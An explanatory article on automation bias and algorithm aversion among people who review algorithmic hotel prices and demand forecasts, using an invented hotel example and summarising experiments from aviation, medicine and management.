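# Automation Bias and Human Oversight of Algorithmic Pricing and Forecasting

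## How automated forecasts and prices reach a human reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking other available evidence. It becomes a business problem when a company uses software to forecast demand or set prices and has a person, the reviewer, approve, change or block the results. The reviewer might be a demand planner at a manufacturer, a category manager at a supermarket chain or the owner of a small hotel. A recommendation is a forecast or price that the software presents either as advice or as a default that takes effect unless someone changes it. A reviewer's change to a recommendation is an override, which the forecasting literature calls a judgmental adjustment. Adherence is the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged.

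The term automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote about it at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), when computers were taking over route planning and fault diagnosis. In a study of pilots soon afterwards, they described the underlying habit as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of watchfully searching for information.

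### From sales history to a price

A hypothetical hotel has 50 rooms. Four weeks before a Saturday night in November, guests have booked 20 of them, and the current price is €120.

A forecasting program compares those 20 bookings with the pace of earlier Saturdays and adjusts for whatever data it has about the date. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine European hotels, for which the data included bookings, local weather, events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. In the invented hotel, the calendar shows a trade fair that weekend. The program forecasts 32 more bookings at €120, and one fewer for every €5 added to the price, which is 56 − 0.2p more bookings at a price of p euros.

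A second program, the price optimiser, then looks for the price that brings in the most money from the 30 remaining rooms. At €120 the hotel would sell all 30 and take €3,600, while at €140 it would sell 28 and take €3,920. No other price does better, so the program recommends €140. Commercial systems follow the same two steps. *Carlson Rezidor Hotel Group Maximizes Revenue Through Improved Demand Management* describes one that began with demand forecasts for 600 US hotels in 2007. The company then added an optimiser that used competitors' rates, the number of unsold rooms, business rules and the price elasticity of demand (how strongly bookings respond to price). A business rule can serve as a guardrail, a fixed limit that applies without anyone's judgment. If the invented hotel capped weekly changes at 20 per cent, the rise from €120 to €140, about 17 per cent, would be allowed.

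The manager then reviews the recommendation. Suppose she accepts it, the booking sites show €140, and 27 more guests book. The hotel adds one entry to its records, 27 bookings at €140, which the next forecast will use.

That line can't show how many guests would have booked at €120, because nobody observes that number. Even if she had kept the old price, the records would show only 30 bookings, because the hotel has no way to count the two people who found it full. Statisticians call this censoring, and it makes demand hard to estimate. Hotels also charge more on busy nights, so raw records show high prices alongside high sales, as if guests did not mind paying more. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner address this problem in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* by using managers' delays in reviewing recommendations. When a manager takes days to review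 a changed recommendation, rooms sell in the meantime at a price that was not set in response to current demand. Sales on those days help to show how guests respond to price alone.

### Where the person stands

The hotel could have involved its manager at a different point, or hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treat this as a design choice that matters because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, ranks ten levels of automation, from no assistance to a system that acts without human intervention. Four arrangements matter most for forecasts and prices.

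In the loosest arrangement, the person decides with advice from the software. The manager sees €140 as a suggestion, and the hotel quotes no price until she enters one. Marriott has handled group bookings this way since late 2006. According to *Marriott International Increases Revenue by Implementing a Group Pricing Optimizer*, the tool recommends a rate to staff as guidance.

Alternatively, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied come close to this. A manager who logged in saw the current and recommended prices for each room. She could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to set her own price, she had to open another screen and type it in. If she did nothing, the old price stayed. Managers often did nothing, because these were family-run hotels where pricing took up a small part of their week.

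When the output takes effect unless changed, doing nothing accepts it. If the €140 price goes live at midnight, for example, the manager has to spot and replace a wrong price before then, and nothing prompts her to check. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing firms combine the arrangements, letting the algorithm change prices by itself within a set range and requiring human approval outside it.

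Finally, the person may only monitor. The software changes prices through the day, and the manager sees totals afterwards, such as the average rate and the number of rooms sold. She never judges the €140 price itself. She can only stop the whole system, including its good prices, so the pattern has to look quite bad before she will do it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, goes further in its outsourcing version. Under its instructions, participants who choose the algorithm in that version let it set every price until the period ends, whereas those in the recommendation version may override it at any time.

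The content of the screen also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that Chen and colleagues built for China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about two thousand hotels. The firm had found that hotel managers would not act on room allocations they could not explain. The designers therefore had the learning algorithm set only the average discount, a number managers already thought about, and left the allocation to a conventional optimiser.

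### The four results of a review

Suppose the organisers have just cancelled the trade fair and emailed the manager. The algorithm has no access to her inbox, so the cancellation is private information, meaning a fact relevant to the outcome that the reviewer has and the algorithm does not. Without the fair, the hotel will get 12 fewer bookings at any price, and the best price is €110. The manager can accept or override the algorithm's price whether the fair is on or cancelled, which gives four possible results.

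| | Manager accepts €140 | Manager overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Fair goes ahead, €140 is a good price | 28 rooms, €3,920 | Keeps €120: 30 rooms, €3,600 |
| Fair cancelled, €140 is a bad price | 16 rooms, €2,240 | Cuts to €110: 22 rooms, €2,420 |

Automation bias belongs in the lower left cell. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the cockpit research, divides the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the manager has the email but clicks accept. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. If the hotel's software normally raises an alert when bookings fall behind but does not this time, a manager who waits for the alert will leave the price too high. Complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less often than the frequency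 and seriousness of its errors warrant, makes both kinds of error more likely. A bad price can also get through without bias. If no email had come and nobody could have known about the fair, accepting €140 would have been reasonable.

The upper right cell shows the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. A manager who remembers last month's absurd recommendation and keeps the rate at €120 loses €320. She may never notice the loss, because the hotel is full, which looks like a success.

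*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. It uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. These terms fit yes-or-no questions best and are harder to apply to prices.

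A manager who agrees with a recommendation may not have relied on it. If she had settled on €140 before she opened the dashboard, the recommendation did not change her decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) therefore includes the decision people made before they saw the advice in its classifications. For prices, the same comparison gives the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved from their first estimate towards the recommendation, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). A manager who first thought of €120, saw a recommendation of €140 and chose €135 moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75.

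Overriding a bad price can also make the result worse. If the manager panics over the cancelled fair and cuts the price to €70, she fills all 30 rooms and earns €2,100, less than the wrong recommendation would have earned. The definition in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) covers such cases because it depends on whether the advice was better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. That is probably the right comparison for prices, which are rarely just right or wrong, but it requires some record of what the person would have done.

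### Why adherence says little by itself

Adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow, is easy for companies to calculate by counting overrides, but it doesn't show whether people overrode the right recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an algorithm that is right in two cases out of three and people who follow it in two cases out of three, an adherence rate of 66.7 per cent. If they override only the wrong recommendations, every final decision is correct, but if they override only correct ones, accuracy falls to 33.3 per cent.

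In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system designed to be right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 per cent and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Their final decisions were therefore right 63.9 per cent of the time, whereas they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all the advice. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they accepted about 72 per cent of the correct advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice, but the difference was far too small for their overrides to improve accuracy. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment excluded professional dealers. A hotel manager who has an email about a cancelled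 fair is better placed to judge a price than they were.

The same experiment shows that final accuracy can improve without better oversight. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent with the bare verdict and 66.9 per cent with the fullest display, because people with the fullest display agreed more often with a system that was usually right. They corrected wrong advice in 8.9 per cent of all trials, against 10.9 per cent with the bare verdict.

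*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but judges perfectly, in each case, whether the AI or the human is likelier to be right. The gap between their results is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. The framework separately calculates whether the person follows the AI too often or too rarely overall.

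Measured adherence depends on whether one counts price updates or recommendations. In the hotels studied by Garcia and colleagues, 66.5 per cent of price updates copied the recommendation exactly, rising to 84 per cent where the old price had matched the old recommendation. But managers updated a given price only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about every seven, so most recommendations never took effect. If the same hotels had let recommended prices go live by default, the same inactivity would have counted as acceptance.

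### Accurate, profitable, good for guests

So far, a "good" price has meant one that maximises revenue, but a recommendation or an override can separately pass or fail at least three tests.

Forecast accuracy is the easiest to score. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 28 bookings, a planner changes this to 25, and 24 guests book. The override reduces the error from four rooms to one, so the forecast value added, which is the algorithm's error minus the error after the override, is three rooms. A positive figure means the override improved the forecast, but not necessarily the hotel's revenue. A program could correctly predict that the hotel will sell out at €120 even if a different price would have earned €320 more.

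Large pricing errors also lose disproportionately more money than small ones. Garcia and colleagues model the hotel's profit as Π₀ − η(p − p*)², where Π₀ is the highest attainable profit, p* is the price that yields it, and η sets how costly errors are, so the loss grows with the square of the pricing error. Revenue in the invented hotel follows the same form with η = 0.2, as long as rooms do not run out, so a price €10 off loses €20 and a price €30 off loses €180. An override that removes one large error can therefore be worth more than many small corrections, even if the average forecast hardly improves.

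The price that brings in the most revenue may not be the most profitable. If each occupied room costs the hotel €20 in cleaning and breakfast, the most profitable price during the fair is €150, which yields €3,380, against €3,360 at €140. An override from €140 to €150 would therefore count as an improvement if judged by profit, but it would leave guests about €270 worse off, because 26 of them would each pay €10 more and two who would have been slightly better off with a room would stay away.

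There is little evidence on that last test. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) argues that better pricing can fill more rooms and help guests who travel off-peak, but that aggressive pricing can put essential services out of reach of price-sensitive people. It recommends that revenue managers review prices before they take effect, especially large changes. These are design recommendations, not measurements. Garcia and colleagues do look for signs that collusion pushes recommendations upwards, and find none. But they chose hotels that were not next door to another client of the same software company, so their result is weak evidence about neighbouring rivals that share an algorithm. A dashboard that shows only the current and recommended prices also gives the manager no figure for what guests stand to lose.

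## Why reviewers miss errors and accept wrong advice

When a hotel manager accepts the software's price of €140 despite an email in her inbox cancelling the trade fair, the mistake usually began earlier. The software's prices have looked sensible for months, so she spends less time checking each one and more on other work, such as dealing with a broken boiler or covering for a sick receptionist. When she sees the €140, she takes it as a sign of how busy the town will be that weekend instead of looking into that herself, so she doesn't search her email for relevant news.

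Alternatively, she read the email that morning and accepted €140 anyway because she assumed the software had already allowed for the cancellation. Guests see the same price either way, but in this case she compared the evidence with the price before deferring to the software. Putting the email next to the price would help a manager who had not looked at it, but might not help one who had and still trusted the software.

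### Steady automation and divided attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout four half-hour sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

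After about 20 minutes, people monitoring the unchanging routine caught far fewer of its failures than people monitoring the changing one. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so a good record may not fully explain the difference. Perhaps people stop paying attention to a machine that always behaves the same way, even when it isn't very good. When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine changed. The lapse appeared when they had other work to do while monitoring steady automation, and the owner of a small hotel uses her pricing software under much the same conditions.

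*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trips of just over eight minutes, tracking a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight trips, 100 events required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

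Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The difference shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors. Commission errors were more common. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

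According to the published paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed people with it. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated this gap as cause for alarm about cockpit design. In the NASA report, however, the students with the aid had higher total scores.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
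| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students made about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. The second figure is probably a little too high, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, and students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. Every miss also counted equally. If a miss on one of the twelve faulty events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary miss, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a pricing system, the ratio could easily be higher, since a price that is €30 off loses nine times as much as one that is €10 off.

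The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Their feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map was a better predictor of errors, correlating at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. They seem to have treated monitoring as the aid's job, whatever they thought of its accuracy. In a follow-up experiment with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, which is discouraging for companies that have two managers sign off a price.

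### How a lapse becomes a habit

Researchers at first treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a shortcut in decision-making. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines the two in one model based on attention. How prone people are to complacency depends on how readily they trust machines, how reliable and consistent the system is, and their workload. People who are prone to it pay less attention to the raw information behind the system's output. They may skip some of it or look at it without taking it in. When the system is wrong, they then fail to correct it and make an omission or commission error.

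The model also explains why people skip checks more often over time. Automation is right most of the time, so skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, and the person learns that skipping is safe. Parasuraman and Manzey call this learned carelessness. A failure has the opposite effect if the person notices it, because trust then drops sharply and recovers slowly. The model is a diagram without equations, so it cannot predict how much less a manager will check a system that is right 95 per cent of the time than one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

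### Failing to look and choosing to defer

Students in the simulator may have made commission errors because they didn't check the gauges, or because they checked them and believed the aid instead. Skitka's group tried to separate these explanations by telling students what the gauges showed. They asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right.

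On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. A version about a car's warning computer, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka's report concludes that the commission errors in the simulator came from a failure to check, since people who had both sources in front of them showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft version, though, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. The test was also easier than a hotel manager's task, because the students were told how reliable each source was, while a manager isn't told how likely a recommended price or a conflicting email is to be right.

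Medical experiments also point to deference, because a doctor reading a scan has the evidence on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, details the best-known example, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

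When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones. Very experienced radiologists did much better, falling from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. Experience seems to have protected radiologists better against false alarms than against false reassurance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that the less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a category that overstated the risk, while omission errors were similar at every level of experience.

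These falls probably overstate the harm wrong suggestions did compared with no suggestion at all. They are measured against results with correct suggestions, which presumably raised scores. The researchers also invented the product and chose how often it would be wrong.

Doctors defer to people as well as machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice written by people, but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that wrong advice made diagnoses worse under either label. Romeo and Conti point out that the radiologists in that experiment rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. Asking hotel managers whether they trust the pricing software may therefore reveal little about whether they follow it.

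A missing warning or prediction can mislead people just as a system's advice can. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan has led readers to miss cancers they had found without it. In a study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the AI withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians wrongly ruled out a problem. Perhaps clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A demand planner who checks only the products on the software's exception list may likewise assume that the others are fine.

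Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the word suggests a faulty attitude. Companies then respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, a planner who has one afternoon to review 3,000 products will miss problems the software does not flag, whatever her attitude to it.

### How often professionals follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review centred on healthcare, pooled experiments that compared people with and without decision-support software. When the software was wrong, its users were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than people without it (risk ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If people working unaided got 20 of every 100 such cases wrong, people with bad advice would get about 25 wrong. This increase is far smaller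 than the drop in the mammography experiment, partly because the pooled figure compares bad advice with no advice.

Romeo and Conti's review of newer systems covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. In one healthcare experiment, 30 physicians read heart traces with automated diagnoses, some of which were wrong. The wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 84.9 to 41.7 per cent among doctors training in cardiology and from 86.4 to 27.4 per cent among the others. Across the review, professional experience was the most consistent protection. Less experienced clinicians followed wrong advice even when they felt sure of themselves.

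The review cannot show how common automation bias is. It includes studies of automation bias and over-reliance but leaves out experiments on trust that addressed neither. The most common measure in those studies is agreement with wrong recommendations, which also counts people who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

Some of the newest medical experiments count only errors that people were unlikely to have made without the system, and their figures are much lower. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, AI assistance improved performance overall, but the rate of such errors was about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to tell. It did draw people's answers closer to the system's wrong output, so the errors were probably more serious.

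*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. In the first half of the trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI as without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers classed 12 readings as harm from adopting a wrong output. Those 12 are 0.2 per cent of all assisted readings, but 10 per cent of the readings in which the AI was wrong, which are the only ones where this kind of harm could occur. A pricing company that reports harm as a share of all its prices will likewise get a reassuringly low figure, but that figure will reflect the quality of the software more than the performance of the people checking it.

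Other recent studies found stronger effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support pushed accuracy well below what people achieved alone. A randomised trial in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found significant automation bias among physicians who used a large language model for diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that such trials mostly rely on written case descriptions. Doctors cannot learn anything about the patient beyond what is written, so these experiments cannot show whether they would have asked another question.

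### Studies that found little or no bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, such as whether to renew a teacher's contract. They gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments showed no automation bias in the sense of giving advice extra weight because it comes from a machine.

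They did find what the researchers call selective adherence, in which participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype. Romeo and Conti recount that participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Two other studies in the review, from 2023 and 2024, also found confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits an existing belief, but no evidence of automation bias.

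These results narrow the claim, but they don't show that people resist wrong advice, since people may accept bad predictions from a machine and a colleague equally readily. The results also suggest that a hotel manager who already expects the town to be busy may accept a price of €140 because it agrees with her, when she might have rejected €110 from the same software. Her override record would then reflect her own opinions more than the software's mistakes.

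Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the three that found it among such experts found much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the AI's answers properly. The groups are small, and the mammography experiment is evidence that experts can show the bias on familiar tasks, but results from online workers probably overstate the problem among professionals.

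Experts can also rely too little on good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without access. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Because results vary this much, a single rate of automation bias is unlikely to hold across settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the task, the interface and people's accountability as apparent reasons for the differences.

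### When it makes sense not to check

Some of what researchers call complacency may be good sense. If a system is nearly always right and checking takes time, nobody should check everything. For a single price, a check is worth making when

q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance that the price is wrong, d is the chance that a check will reveal the error, L is the money that correcting it would save and c is the cost of the check. In the invented hotel, correcting €140 to €110 after the cancellation saves €180. Suppose a check takes ten minutes of the manager's time, worth €4, and finds four errors in five. If one price in 20 contains an error of this size, a check brings in €7.20 on average and is worth making. At one price in 50 it brings in €2.88, and the manager should leave the price alone. She will then accept a bad price now and again, and no one could fairly call that a bias.

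Moray and Inagaki (2000) criticized the research on monitoring in *Attention and complacency*, arguing that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

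Reliance on advice counts as bias only if the advice changed the outcome, which a study can show with a comparison group or a record of what people thought beforehand. Evidence against the advice must also have been available, and looking for it must have been worth the effort, given what people could have known at the time about the system's error rate and how serious a mistake would have been. To show that people favour machines in particular, a study must also test the same advice from a human source, as the Dutch experiments did.

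The simulator experiment with 80 students meets these standards fairly well. It had a comparison group, the students could check the gauges at a glance, and they knew that the aid could fail. Students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the tasks just as hard. These results count against the main alternative explanation, that students sensibly used the attention they saved to steer. However, the experiment didn't specify how much a mistake mattered, so it can't show how much checking would have been right.

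The mammography experiment is harder to interpret because its radiologists had just seen the system make ten correct suggestions in a row. The system was right in 70 per cent of the next 40 cases, and a system with that accuracy would produce such a run about once in 35 attempts. The radiologists therefore had good reason to think it more accurate than it was, and some of their deference was reasonable. Still, experienced radiologists who rate four out of five mammograms correctly have evidence from their own reading, and they should not have deferred as often as they did, even to a system that seemed trustworthy.

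A reviewer may also skip checks because her interests differ from the company's. If the hotel belongs to a chain and the manager bears none of the €180 loss, she gains nothing by spending ten minutes on a check. Skipping it is then rational for her, even though it is expensive for the chain. This looks the same in the records as automation bias, but it comes from her incentives, so teaching her about psychology won't change it. Merely telling people that they are responsible may not change it either. In an experiment on personnel selection covered by Romeo and Conti, people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when given information about its possible errors, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference.

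### From gauges and scans to forecasts and prices

A few of these experiments included managers. Keding and Meissner (2021) studied 150 senior executives making decisions about research and development investments. AI advice improved their decisions and made them more confident, but they also overestimated the AI's reliability and relied on it too much because it seemed objective. This suggests that seniority and commercial experience do not remove the problem. The finding may not fully apply to hotel managers or demand planners, though, because they go through hundreds of small decisions rather than one-off investment choices.

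A pilot who doubts a warning can check a gauge, which was always right in the experiments, but nothing on a pricing dashboard shows the correct price. The evidence against €140 is an email, and the manager has to find it, realise that it matters and work out how many bookings the fair would have brought. Romeo and Conti summarise earlier research in which automation bias tended to increase when verification was harder, even when people had only one task. People who did nothing but monitor performed well in the 1993 flight simulation, but that result may therefore not carry over to a full-time pricing analyst.

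A reviewer who sets a price can also be partly misled by a wrong recommendation. Suppose the manager reads the cancellation email before she opens the dashboard and decides on €112. She then sees the recommendation of €140, wonders whether she is being too pessimistic and settles on €130. The best price is €110, so she loses €80, compared with less than €1 at her own first figure. Her weight of advice is 0.64, yet a company that counts overrides would record that she overrode the software. Studies that count accepted and rejected advice also miss this error. It is a form of anchoring, in which a number that people have already seen influences their judgment. Several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review found that people followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before forming their own view, and most pricing dashboards would show the advice first.

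Managers get late and incomplete feedback on whether a price was right. Participants in a flight simulator can see within seconds that a gauge has moved into the red. But if the manager accepts €140 after the cancellation, the low sales four weeks later look like a slow November weekend rather than a pricing mistake. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, noticing a failure interrupts learned carelessness, so managers who rarely notice failures might grow more careless than pilots do. No experiment in the reviews tests this directly. Forecasters get better feedback in one respect, because they can eventually compare the forecast with actual sales, although a stockout or a full hotel hides part of the demand.

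Short experiments limit what we can predict about daily work. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool*, reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support and found that most of the interface experiments lasted a single session. The longer-term evidence they cite includes interviews with logistics planners, whose work is close to demand planning. The planners' trust grew as the system reduced their workload and they came to understand how it behaved. It weakened when the system behaved inconsistently or changed often, even if performance remained acceptable. In the 1993 simulation, however, changes in the system's behaviour kept people alert. Planners might therefore check a forecasting system more closely if it changes every few weeks, but also become less willing to use it.

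## Why reviewers reject or change good recommendations

A hotel manager charges €120, and her software correctly recommends €140 during the trade fair. If she keeps her price at €120, she ignores the better number. If she raises it only to €125, she uses the recommendation but gives it too little weight.

### Measuring how far people move

The weight of advice expresses this as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

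Suppose a demand planner expects to sell 100 coats next month. After seeing the software's forecast of 140, she submits 110. She has moved 10 coats toward the software's forecast, out of a gap of 40, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. The measure is undefined if she and the software initially agreed, because the denominator is zero. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, say to 95.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on who forecasts better. If the planner's errors and the software's are independent, and neither forecast tends to be too high or too low, the weight with the smallest average squared error is

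w* = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_S²),

where σ_P is the planner's typical error and σ_S is the software's. Two equally good forecasters should meet halfway. If the planner typically misses by 20 coats and the software by 10, the best weight is 0.8, which brings the typical error down to about 9 coats. Accepting the software's forecast outright gives 10. A weight of 0.25 gives about 15, so this planner would do far better to accept every forecast than to keep nudging her own.

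People tend to adjust their estimates too little when given advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier research in which people shifted 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would usually have been more accurate. A mean shift hides a lot of variation. A mean of 25 per cent could come from a team in which everyone moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, or from one in which a quarter of the planners adopt it and the rest ignore it.

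### When the recommendation comes first

The formula needs an initial estimate, and a planner whose screen opens with the software's forecast never records one. The company's records show only that she changed the forecast from 140 coats to 110. If she would have said 100 on her own, her weight of advice was 0.25. If she would have said 80, it was 0.5. If she would have said 110, it was 0, meaning the software didn't influence her.

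Seeing 140 first may also change what she believes, through the same anchoring that pulled the hotel manager from €112 to €130 after the fair was called off. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) gives an idea of how strong anchoring is. Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Their forecasts differed from a statistical model's by an average of 8.18 percentiles when they saw the model's forecast first, and 18.66 when they didn't see it.

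The gap was 56 per cent smaller for those who saw the model's number first. This roughly corresponds to giving that number a weight of 56 per cent, well above the usual 30 to 35 per cent. The comparison is loose because these participants saw the output of an expert-built model rather than one stranger's guess, and some of them presumably used it on purpose. The experiment can't separate anchoring from sensible reliance on a good model. In this case, the model's influence kept people from making very large errors.

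Asking people for an initial estimate may change how they respond to advice. A planner who has just entered 100 may want to defend that number, so the weight people give to advice in laboratory experiments could understate how much software influences those who never write down their own estimate. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that the laboratory figures apply unchanged to people using a company's dashboard.

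### Losing confidence after an error

The best-known explanation for why people reject good forecasts comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all ten predictions in the paid round, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

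Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They also found it when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across all five studies, 741 people saw the results of both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

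Participants lost more confidence in the model than in themselves after seeing errors. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while people who had watched the model rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the larger airline study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people actually got about two. Anyone who expects 30 exact answers will see a normal performance as a failure. Some loss of confidence is then reasonable, but switching to a less accurate forecaster is a mistake.

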